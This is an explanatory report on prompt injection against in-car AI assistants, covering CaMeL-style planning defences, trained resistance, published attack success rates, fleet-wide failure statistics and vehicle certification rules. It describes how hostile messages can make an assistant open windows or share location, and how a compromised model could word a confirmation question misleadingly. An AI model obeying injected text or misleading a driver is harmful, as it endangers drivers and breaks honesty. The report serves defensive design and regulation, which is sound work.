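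CaMeL also needs more computation. With GPT-4o, the median task took about 2.8 times as much input and 2.7 times as much output as without a defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The driver would probably have to wait longer as a result.

Some of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before it receives any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool. A carmaker defines its own vehicle tools, so it could write each description once.

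GPT-5.5, one of the newest models tested, resisted every attack on this benchmark without CaMeL, so adding it would reduce the number of completed tasks with no measurable gain in security. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this result may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks, and that stronger ones have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale tests. The main reason to use CaMeL anyway is that its protection of the plan doesn't depend on how persuasive a message is.

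CaMeL's protection depends on outside text never reaching a planning model as a request. In every attack that succeeded against it in the study, one agent included outside text in the request it wrote for another, and the second agent planned its actions from that request as if the user had written it. This is a serious problem for a car in which one main agent directs several others, the arrangement that China's automotive engineers expect. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed it by making agents send instructions and data separately, with an interpreter that keeps tool output out of the instructions. No attack then succeeded, but the change lowered scores on the second benchmark by a further 3.2 points on average.

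### Reading a message aloud, then warming the cabin

Suppose a driver says, "Read me my new message, then make it a bit warmer." The message is from an unknown number and tells the assistant to open the windows. With a CaMeL-style design, the request would go through these steps:

| Step | Component | What it receives | Effect of the stranger's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Planning model | The driver's words and the list of tools | None, because the message has not yet arrived |
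| Fetch | Ordinary code | The new message | None; the code stores it and tags it as outside text |
| Read aloud | Speech software | The text of the message | The driver hears it |
| Warm the cabin | Ordinary code | The planned call to raise the temperature | None; the plan has no call to open a window |

If the driver wanted a summary instead, the quarantined model would write it. The stranger could make the summary false but still couldn't open the windows.

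The protection weakens as the driver lets the message determine more of what the assistant does. If the driver asks for whatever temperature Anna suggests in her text, Anna supplies a value, and a policy can check that it is reasonable. If the driver says to turn on the seat heating if Anna writes that she is cold, her message determines whether that happens, but the driver has approved both outcomes. If the driver says to do whatever Anna's message says, the assistant can't plan anything in advance. It would have to read the message out and wait for a new request.

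Few drivers are likely to need that last request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concluded that an email and calendar assistant's choice and order of actions should hardly ever depend on untrusted text, so planning first would make it only slightly less useful.

The design doesn't protect the driver from what they hear. A message could contain a false warning about the car, so the speech software should at least announce the sender before reading the text. Stappen and colleagues also describe an attack in which a manipulated WhatsApp message persuades the driver to make the harmful request. The planning model would correctly treat that request as the driver's own, so only limits that apply to everyone, such as an interlock, would still help.

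### Trained resistance and filters

The most widely used defences try to make the model ignore hostile text or to remove the text before the model reads it. When they work, they barely inconvenience the driver. They are the only defences discussed here that can prevent a false summary, because limiting the assistant's tools does not affect what it says.

Google DeepMind (2025) describes training Gemini on a large set of automatically generated attacks, which taught it to ignore the embedded instruction and carry out the user's request. The training lowered the attack success rate without much effect on ordinary tasks. Google combines it with the classifiers, link checks and confirmation requests described earlier.

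AI companies publish some results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* summarises the results in Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI added its figures to the GPT-5.6 card in August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

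| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Test by the security company Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same Gray Swan test | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same Gray Swan test | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same Gray Swan test | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 (all versions) | Attacks typed directly into the chat | About 0.05% |
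| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol | Attacks through tools and outside content | 2.94%, 3.32% and 3.77% |
| Gemini 3 series | None published | – |

The two companies used different tests, so their figures don't show whose models are safer. In OpenAI's tests, attacks through outside content, the route that matters most for a car, succeeded about 60 to 75 times as often as direct ones. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, without giving a figure.

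In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found no published prompt injection results for the Gemini 3 series. VentureBeat reported separately that Google claims greater resistance in its Gemini 3 model card but gives no success rate. The missing results are a problem because Google is putting Gemini into millions of cars.

A good score may also come from safeguards added to the product rather than from the model itself. In VentureBeat's comparison, attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without added safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. A carmaker that licenses a model should therefore find out whether the safeguards come with it.

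Dziemian (2026) reports on a Gray Swan contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, and some attacks succeeded against every model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives success rates of 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. These rates may understate what attackers can achieve. When OpenAI recreated an earlier contest with an automated attacker, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

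Filters have the same weakness, and testers have defeated many published filters by adapting their attacks to them. David C warns particularly against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that better training will end prompt injection. David C, writing for the agency, sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix it as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection, and advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop it. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for it. A carmaker following this advice would use training and filters to make successful attacks rarer, but wouldn't connect the model to any function that is safe only if those defences never fail.

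### One message, 100,000 cars

A failure rate that seems low for one car can still produce many failures across a fleet. If a defence fails once in 1,000 attempts and the assistants in 100,000 cars all read the same hostile message, the expected number of failures is 100,000 × 1/1,000 = 100. If the cars' outcomes are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so the total will nearly always be between 70 and 130.

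The outcomes may not be independent, because the cars can have the same model, the same standing instructions and the same filter. In the extreme case, a message works on every car or on none. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then mean that, on average, one message in 1,000 works on all 100,000 cars and the rest do nothing. The average is still 100 failures per message, but the maker would see a long run of harmless attempts and then see the whole fleet fail, perhaps within an hour if drivers check their messages on the way to work.

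Real fleets fall between these cases because models respond with some randomness and cars differ in software versions and settings. But an attacker can bring the result closer to the worse case by testing messages on one car and sending only a message that works. The average over all messages is then a poor measure of the danger.

Layered defences are also weaker when their failures share a cause. Suppose a filter misses 1 hostile message in 20 and the model obeys 1 in 50. If the failures are unrelated, both defences fail together once in 1,000 attempts. If the filter misses every message that the model would obey, they fail together once in 50. With one hostile message sent to each of 100,000 cars, that is 2,000 cars instead of 100.

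Testing can't easily rule out low rates of successful attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded no successes in 949 attacks on some models, but their 95% confidence interval still extends to 0.4%, or 400 cars in 100,000. As a rule of thumb, if *n* attacks all fail, the success rate is probably below 3/*n*. A carmaker would therefore need about 300,000 attacks, all failing, to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, and the result would cover only the kinds of attack tested.

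A shared cause makes repair easier, because one change on the maker's servers can protect every car. David C recommends recording tool calls, including failed ones, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. A maker that saw many cars reject the same unusual request within a few minutes could stop its assistants from reading messages until engineers find the cause.

Whether 100 failures are tolerable depends on the function. People would complain about 100 overheated cabins, but open windows in 100 parked cars could lead to thefts.

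### When a spoken "yes" is weak protection

Asking the driver before acting may help, because the driver knows what they wanted, but it also takes their attention off the road, and a distracted driver may not judge the question well.

In a University of Utah study of ten in-vehicle systems, drivers' attention remained impaired for up to 27 seconds after they finished a task such as making a call or choosing music. This often-quoted figure comes from *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile III* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2015), produced for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety.

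The figure is a maximum that applies to the worst-performing systems in the study, according to Insurance Journal's *Using Hands-Free Technology While Driving Is ‘Surprisingly’ Risky* (2015). Those systems predate language-model assistants, and answering one question is probably less demanding than making a call. But the study shows that distraction can continue after the conversation ends, so a maker should take into account the distraction each confirmation may cause.

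Moving the question to the screen creates a different problem, because it draws the driver's eyes from the road. *Assessing the visual and cognitive demands of in-vehicle information systems* describes road tests of a Chevrolet Equinox and a Volvo XC60 from 2013. Drivers looked away from the road more often and for longer with the screen and controls than with voice control, but they rated voice control as more mentally demanding.

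Stappen and colleagues warn that the mental load of driving also makes people likely to confirm requests they would otherwise question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues raise the same concern about tired or overloaded users, and note that reviewing an action by voice can be much harder than reviewing it at a desk. A driver can't glance back at the details of a spoken question, and drivers who are asked to confirm everything get used to saying yes without listening.

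A driver's spoken "yes" offers the least protection when the model that read the hostile text also writes the confirmation question. The model could ask whether to "finish setting up the trip" when the tool call would actually send the driver's location to a stranger. Ordinary code should build the question from the tool call and include the source of the request. Few drivers would agree if asked, "A text from an unknown number asks me to open the windows. Should I?"

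Spoken confirmation is also weak because a passenger or a voice on the radio could say yes. A button on the steering wheel would rule out the radio and most passengers. The car should treat silence as a refusal, because a driver dealing with traffic may not answer.

Asking the driver to confirm an action works best when the action is rare, easy to describe and not urgent, such as sending someone the car's location. Where possible, the car should ask only when parked. Confirmation is a poor safeguard for anything that could cause a crash within seconds, because the driver has the least attention to spare at those moments.

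## Which certification methods carry over

Interlocks and privilege limits protect drivers only if makers build them correctly, and regulators have two main ways to check. They can test the product, for example by measuring a car's stopping distance, or they can audit the process by which the maker finds and handles risks. Cybersecurity rules rely mostly on audits, so they can cover attacks that their drafters didn't foresee, but an audit reveals little about how a particular assistant responds to a hostile message.

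The EU, Japan and many other countries apply UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and UN Regulation 156 on software updates through type approval. China has its own standards, and the United States lets makers certify their own cars. Engineers in all these markets also use voluntary ISO standards.

| Rule | Subject | Who assesses | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity | An approval authority or the test organisation it appoints | Before a model goes on sale, then through yearly reports; the maker's certificate lasts up to three years |
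| UN Regulation 156 | Software updates | The same bodies; the maker assesses each update | Before a model goes on sale, then at each update |
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in electronics and software | The maker and its suppliers, sometimes with an outside assessor | Mainly during development |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault | The maker and its suppliers | During development and after release |
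| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in safety-related systems | The maker and its suppliers | During development and after release |
| GB 44495 (China) | Cybersecurity | The government, using laboratory tests | Before a model goes on sale; new models since January 2026 |
| US federal rules | Vehicle safety standards and defects | The maker certifies; NHTSA investigates | Mostly after sale |

### How Regulation 155 reaches an assistant

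Under Regulation 155, an authority first audits the maker's procedures for finding, treating and monitoring risks (its cybersecurity management system), then assesses each vehicle type. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), a document from Italy's transport ministry, the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, for example, sets out a separate workflow for each stage. In the EU, the rule has applied to new car models since July 2022 and to existing ones since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority.

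The regulation took effect in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release, and does not mention language models, but its wording is broad enough to cover assistants. The version in the Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires the carmaker to carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that includes the car's interactions with external systems. The assessment must cover a long list of threats and any other relevant risk.

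One listed threat, "accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source", nearly describes prompt injection. Another is manipulating functions that operate a car remotely, which would fit an outside agent that unlocks the doors. A third is tricking an innocent person into enabling an attack, for example when a message persuades a driver to make a harmful request.

The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a threat as anything that might cause an unwanted incident and harm a system, an organisation or a person. A maker would therefore find it hard to argue that a stranger's text message falls outside the definition because the message damages no component. The argument is stronger for a false spoken warning, which operates no vehicle function.

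The authority must test a vehicle as well as read the maker's documents. It tests a sample of risks, focusing on those the maker rated high. The feasibility of a prompt injection is hard to rate, and if a maker gives prompt injection a low rating because the model resisted the maker's own attacks, the authority may never test for it.

### Faults, and hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with faults. Engineers score each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often drivers are in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily they could avoid harm. The scores give a safety level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. For the sudden loss of both headlights, engineers might score severity 3 out of 3, exposure 3 out of 4 because most driving is on lit roads or in daylight, and controllability 2 out of 3 because most drivers could still stop safely. These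 scores give level B.

That rating applies to the lighting function regardless of what turns the lights off. The standard is harder to apply to the assistant. A model that follows instructions in a stranger's email is running the software the maker installed, on working hardware, so engineers can't identify a fault in the usual sense. Makers commonly treat infotainment as needing only ordinary quality control. But if an infotainment component can send requests to a component with a safety level, ISO 26262 requires the maker to show that errors in the infotainment component can't cause the other to violate its safety requirements. This requirement, called freedom from interference, is the most useful part of the standard for assistants because it justifies putting an interlock in the headlight control unit.

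ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. The Z20's misread voice command is a fair example. Under the standard, engineers sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then search for unknown hazardous ones. But the standard was written with driver assistance and automated driving in mind, and it applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms for awareness of the surroundings, so voice control of the headlights is at best a borderline case.

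ISO 21448 also excludes cybersecurity threats. The same loss of lighting on the road therefore falls under ISO 21448 if the assistant misheard the driver, but under Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 if a stranger's message caused it. A maker with separate safety and security teams could analyse the event twice and reach different conclusions, or each team could leave it to the other.

The newest of the three, ISO/PAS 8800, dates from December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and it addresses errors in the output of AI components in safety-related systems. Engineers have to consider AI outside the vehicle if it can affect the vehicle's safety, but the specification does not govern that AI's development. If an assistant's model runs on a supplier's servers, the carmaker would have to deal with the consequences of a bad answer but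 could require the supplier to follow the specification only by contract. The specification does not apply to the assistant if the carmaker decides that it isn't safety-related.

These standards influence approval even though none of them is law. Regulation 155 requires authorities to employ people who understand automotive risk assessment, and a footnote gives ISO 26262, an early version of ISO 21448, and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples. The regulation does not require expertise in language models.

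### China and the United States

Like Regulation 155, GB 44495 requires a management system, but it adds specific technical requirements and test methods. A car must check that a remote command is authentic, refuse unauthorised commands and keep a log of them. The authenticity check would not stop an attack through an outside agent, because the agent holds the owner's login, but the log would help investigators afterwards.

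China's proposed rules on physical controls do not fill this gap. Neither Caixin Global's account nor Internet Info Agency's describes a limit on what a voice assistant may operate. The industry ministry released the rules as a draft on 12 February 2026, according to Caixin Global, so they were not a response to the Z20 crash. Internet Info Agency later described the button requirements as new rules, but it is unclear whether the ministry changed the text after the crash.

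A February 2025 notice may matter more. Caixin Global reports that it requires makers of connected cars to register software upgrades with the authorities. The notice addresses changes like the over-the-air fix for the Z20, though such a fix can reach drivers within a day.

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no authority approves the cars before sale. None of those standards covers cybersecurity or voice assistants, and NHTSA's cybersecurity advice is voluntary. The agency's main power is to investigate safety defects and order recalls after cars are sold. The Jeep recall showed that a security flaw can count as a defect before anyone has been hurt.

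This system covers an assistant without having to define one, because it applies to defects regardless of the technology that causes them. NHTSA said in 2016 that software, including updates after sale, counts as vehicle equipment. It is less clear whether that includes a model that runs only on another company's servers. A maker that discovers a defect has five working days to report it, but it may see prompt injection as an occasional bad answer and correct it on the server without deciding whether it was a defect.

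### The EU AI Act mostly leaves cars to vehicle law

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which must, among other things, resist attempts to manipulate them. These duties do not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves the requirements for high-risk AI in vehicles to vehicle law. The Act amended the EU's main vehicle regulations, 2018/858 and 2019/2144, so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those regulations.

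The EU changed the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that members adopted it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and postponed the high-risk duties so that standards could be ready first. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* from ERTICO, a European transport technology partnership. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that manage traffic, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

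The arrangement for cars appears unchanged. The title of the final text (European Parliament, 2026) mentions the AI Act and the EU's aviation and machinery regulations, but no vehicle regulation.

A cabin assistant therefore falls between two sets of rules. If it counts as a safety component, vehicle law governs it, but the detailed AI rules under that law are still to come. If it doesn't, it isn't high-risk on that ground, and the Act mainly requires that people know they are talking to an AI. The Act also requires companies to test the most powerful general-purpose models against attackers, but the tests are meant to find large-scale risks to society, not prompt injections such as a stranger's email that makes the assistant open a car window.

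### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose a carmaker's assistant runs on a supplier's servers, and the supplier replaces the language model with a newer one. The car's software, its list of tools and its connection to the server stay the same, but every driver now talks to a model that nobody tested when the authority approved the car.

On the ordinary reading of *UN Regulation No. 156*, the supplier's change is not a software update. The regulation defines software as the part of an "Electronic Control System" that consists of data and instructions. It defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, and carrying out an update means installing and activating something the car has downloaded. The official Spanish text, the Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), has the same definitions. In the supplier's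 case, no package reaches the car and the car installs nothing.

That result is awkward because the regulation requires the right checks for real updates. The maker must determine whether an update adds or alters functions compared with the approved car, whether earlier test results still apply, and which other systems depend on the one it changed. A new model could easily invalidate earlier test results. It might also use a window tool that the old model almost never chose, which the driver would experience as a new function. But the maker has to make these checks and tell drivers what has changed only if there is an update.

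The regulation does not define "Electronic Control System", so a lawyer could argue for a wider reading. If the assistant on the server and the heater in the car together form one system, the model might be part of that system's software. The wording about downloading and installing makes this argument difficult.

Regulation 155 is clearer about the carmaker's duties than about the authority's role. The maker must keep its risk assessment current, check whether its defences still work and manage its dependence on suppliers and service providers. It must therefore reassess an assistant whose model has changed. Whether it must tell the authority immediately depends on a clause requiring it to report any modification of the vehicle type that affects the type's cybersecurity performance or the documents in its approval file.

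It is unclear whether the maker has to report a change of language model. The regulation distinguishes vehicle types partly by the essential aspects of their electronic architecture and external interfaces. Neither has changed, so the maker could argue that it has not modified the type. But the approval file includes the maker's risk assessment and test results. If those results came from attacks on the old language model, they no longer describe the cars on the road, and the maker arguably has to report the change. Otherwise the authority may first hear of it in the yearly report, where the maker must confirm that its defences are still effective.

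| Change | Software update under Regulation 156? | Under Regulation 155 |
|---|---|---|
| New software in the headlight control unit | Yes | Maker reassesses, and reports it if it affects security performance or the approval file |
| New version of the assistant's app, which the car downloads | Probably | Same |
| New model on the supplier's servers | Probably not | Maker reassesses; duty to report unclear |
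| New standing instructions on the servers | Probably not | Maker reassesses; duty to report unclear |
| The maker remotely lets the assistant use a function the car already has | Unclear; stronger case if a setting in the car changes | Maker reassesses; stronger case for reporting |

So the manufacturer needs to review the replacement language model, but prior review by anyone else may not be necessary. The manufacturer can review the replacement only if it knows about the change. The Vehicle Certification Agency explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, so the model's supplier never has to seek approval itself. The agency expects manufacturers to pass security requirements on to their suppliers, and official guidance on the regulation mentions contracts as a way to do this. A contract could require the supplier to give advance notice of every new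 language model, or to keep the old one running until the manufacturer has tested the new one.

The UN group responsible for both regulations could settle the question, but it has been working on other matters. In 2023 its co-chair said its mandate didn't mention AI because the group had identified no AI-specific work, according to *Proposal for an update of Recommendations for Automotive Cyber Security*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. At its April 2026 meeting, the group discussed vehicles that several companies build in stages, remote operation of automated vehicles, and software identification numbers.

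Each of those numbers represents the software relevant to a particular UN regulation, such as the one on steering. A newer version of Regulation 156, the 01 series, makes the numbers mandatory in some cases, and officials are still clarifying when a maker must assign one. No UN regulation is specifically about cabin assistants, so a change of model might not alter any number. The group's mandate also mentions a possible classification of update categories for cars already on the road. A category for server changes that alter what a car does would close this gap.

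### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Even if an authority reviewed the new model, it would have to decide what counts as passing. Suppose testers send the assistant 3,000 hostile messages and it obeys none of them. The 3/*n* rule of thumb, where *n* is the number of messages, gives an upper limit on its failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 5%. A single failure would have raised that upper limit to about 1 in 630.

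The calculation assumes the trials are independent, but testers often write a few dozen attacks and generate many variations of each. If the 3,000 messages are 100 versions of each of 30 attacks, and versions of the same attack tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides about as much evidence as 30 trials. The upper limit is then close to 10%. The result is also too optimistic if the developers used the same messages to improve the filter before the final test.

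A more basic assumption is that the tested messages resemble the ones the assistant will receive. If one in a million messages in a collection makes the model open the windows, testers who draw 3,000 at random have a 99.7% chance of missing them all, and their estimate of the failure rate for that collection will be correct. But an attacker who finds one of the bad messages will send only that one, and the test does not measure that risk.

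Car engineers normally require much lower rates. For random hardware failures, ISO 26262 suggests a target of fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours at levels B and C. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30 million hours without a failure, or 3,400 years for a single car, so engineers calculate hardware rates from data on each component. The standard sets no numerical target for software errors, because these are design mistakes rather than chance events. Neither approach works for a language model. It has no component failure rates to add up, and nobody can inspect its billions of parameters for design mistakes the way a programmer inspects code.

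The result no longer applies once the model is replaced. The 3,000 trials measured the old model, and a new one that is better on average may still follow a message that the old one did not. Testers can rerun the same messages with little effort if a computer does the scoring, but this mainly catches known problems that have returned. To find new problems, the maker would need people or programs to try new attacks on the new model.

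Testing is still worthwhile because one successful attack proves that a weakness exists, which documentation cannot do. Tests can also compare two models under the same conditions, show whether a filter helps, and measure how often ordinary requests go wrong, but they cannot support a claim that an attacker will never find a message that succeeds.

### Certifying the limits around the model

The fixed rules outside the model are much easier to certify. For example, the headlight interlock blocks any request to switch off a moving car's headlights unless it comes from the manual switch. Its inputs are the speed signal (moving, stopped or missing), the request (on or off), the source of the request (the manual switch or anything else) and the current state of the lights (on or off). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, and an engineer can test every one.

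The interlock could fail dangerously in only two of these cases. In both, the lights are on and a request to turn them off comes from something other than the manual switch. In one the car is moving, and in the other the speed signal is missing, which the interlock should treat as if the car were moving. If the lights stay on in both cases, no message to the assistant can turn them off in those conditions, however it is worded.

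A real control unit is more complicated because a request may arrive just as the car starts to move, or two requests may arrive almost together. Engineers can use a model checker, as Nikolaou and colleagues did for CaMeL, or prove mathematically that the program never breaks the rule. Both methods still depend on the speed sensor reporting the correct speed and the hardware working.

It also can't show that the maker chose the right rule. The interlock passes all 24 tests despite the gap at red lights, so a person has to notice that gap. For functions such as the lane keeping aid, there may be no adequate rule to prove.

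But a proof of this kind, unlike test results for the model, still holds after the language model is replaced. It fails only if someone changes the interlock, its inputs or another route to the headlights. Regulation 156 treats changes to the control unit's software, the part of the system that engineers can certify, as updates that the maker has to assess and record.

Regulators already write product rules that work this way. US safety standard No. 118 allows a power window to close only in certain conditions, such as with the ignition on, unless the window reverses when it meets an obstacle. The standard applies to the window, whether the command to close comes from a switch, an app or a language model. It restricts outside agents more than cabin assistants, because drivers normally use a cabin assistant with the ignition on. A similar standard for assistants could name the functions that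 need an interlock and leave the choice of model to manufacturers.

### The case for approving a process

Regulators had good reasons to audit carmakers' procedures under Regulation 155. A test on approval day covers only the attacks known that day, while a car stays on the road for 15 years or more. The regulation requires the maker to watch for new attacks and respond within a reasonable time for as long as cars of that type are in use. This requirement covers prompt injection without amendment, whereas a list of required tests written in 2020 would not have included it.

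The authority can also act on poor procedures. It may check the management system at any time, withdraw the certificate if the maker no longer meets the requirements, and require a fix if a defence has stopped working. A maker that loses the certificate can also lose approval for the vehicles that depend on it. Regulation 156 is weaker on this point, because existing vehicle approvals stay valid when the maker's certificate for software updates expires.

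The objection is that the authority certifies the maker's procedures, not the assistant's behaviour. The Vehicle Certification Agency describes Regulations 155 and 156 as "audit based" and very different from conventional ones. The guidance on showing compliance with Regulation 156 relies on documentation, presentation and audit, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). Regulation 155 does require vehicle tests, but to verify that the maker has implemented the measures it documented. A test can therefore confirm that a car has the documented filter for hostile text without establishing how many attacks get through.

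Two makers could therefore follow equally good procedures and sell assistants that differ greatly in how often they obey a stranger. Both would hold the same certificate, so a buyer could not tell them apart. Stappen and colleagues point out that TARA, the risk assessment behind the certificate, provides the traceability makers need to comply with Regulation 155. But an auditor can confirm that engineers completed every step without knowing whether the feasibility rating for a prompt injection was right.

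Authorities may also apply different standards. The regulation sets no figure for how well a defence must work, but each authority must tell the others, through a secure database, the minimum performance it accepts. In March 2026 Germany reported a case in which one authority certified the maker's procedures and another approved the vehicle, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. Germany proposed that a single authority do both. The UK replied that this would have huge consequences for makers that work with several authorities.

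Given this objection, auditors should ask for different evidence about different parts of the system. The objection is not a reason to replace audits with product tests, since no practical test could certify that a language model will resist every attacker. For the model, auditors could ask how the maker learns of a new version, who attacks it before drivers use it, and how quickly the maker can return to the old one. For the limits around the model, they could ask for the complete list of functions the assistant can operate and a test or proof of every interlock. Regulation 155 already gives them grounds to ask, because it requires authorities to refuse approval if the maker's own testing was not "appropriate and sufficient". Each authority decides what those words mean for an assistant.
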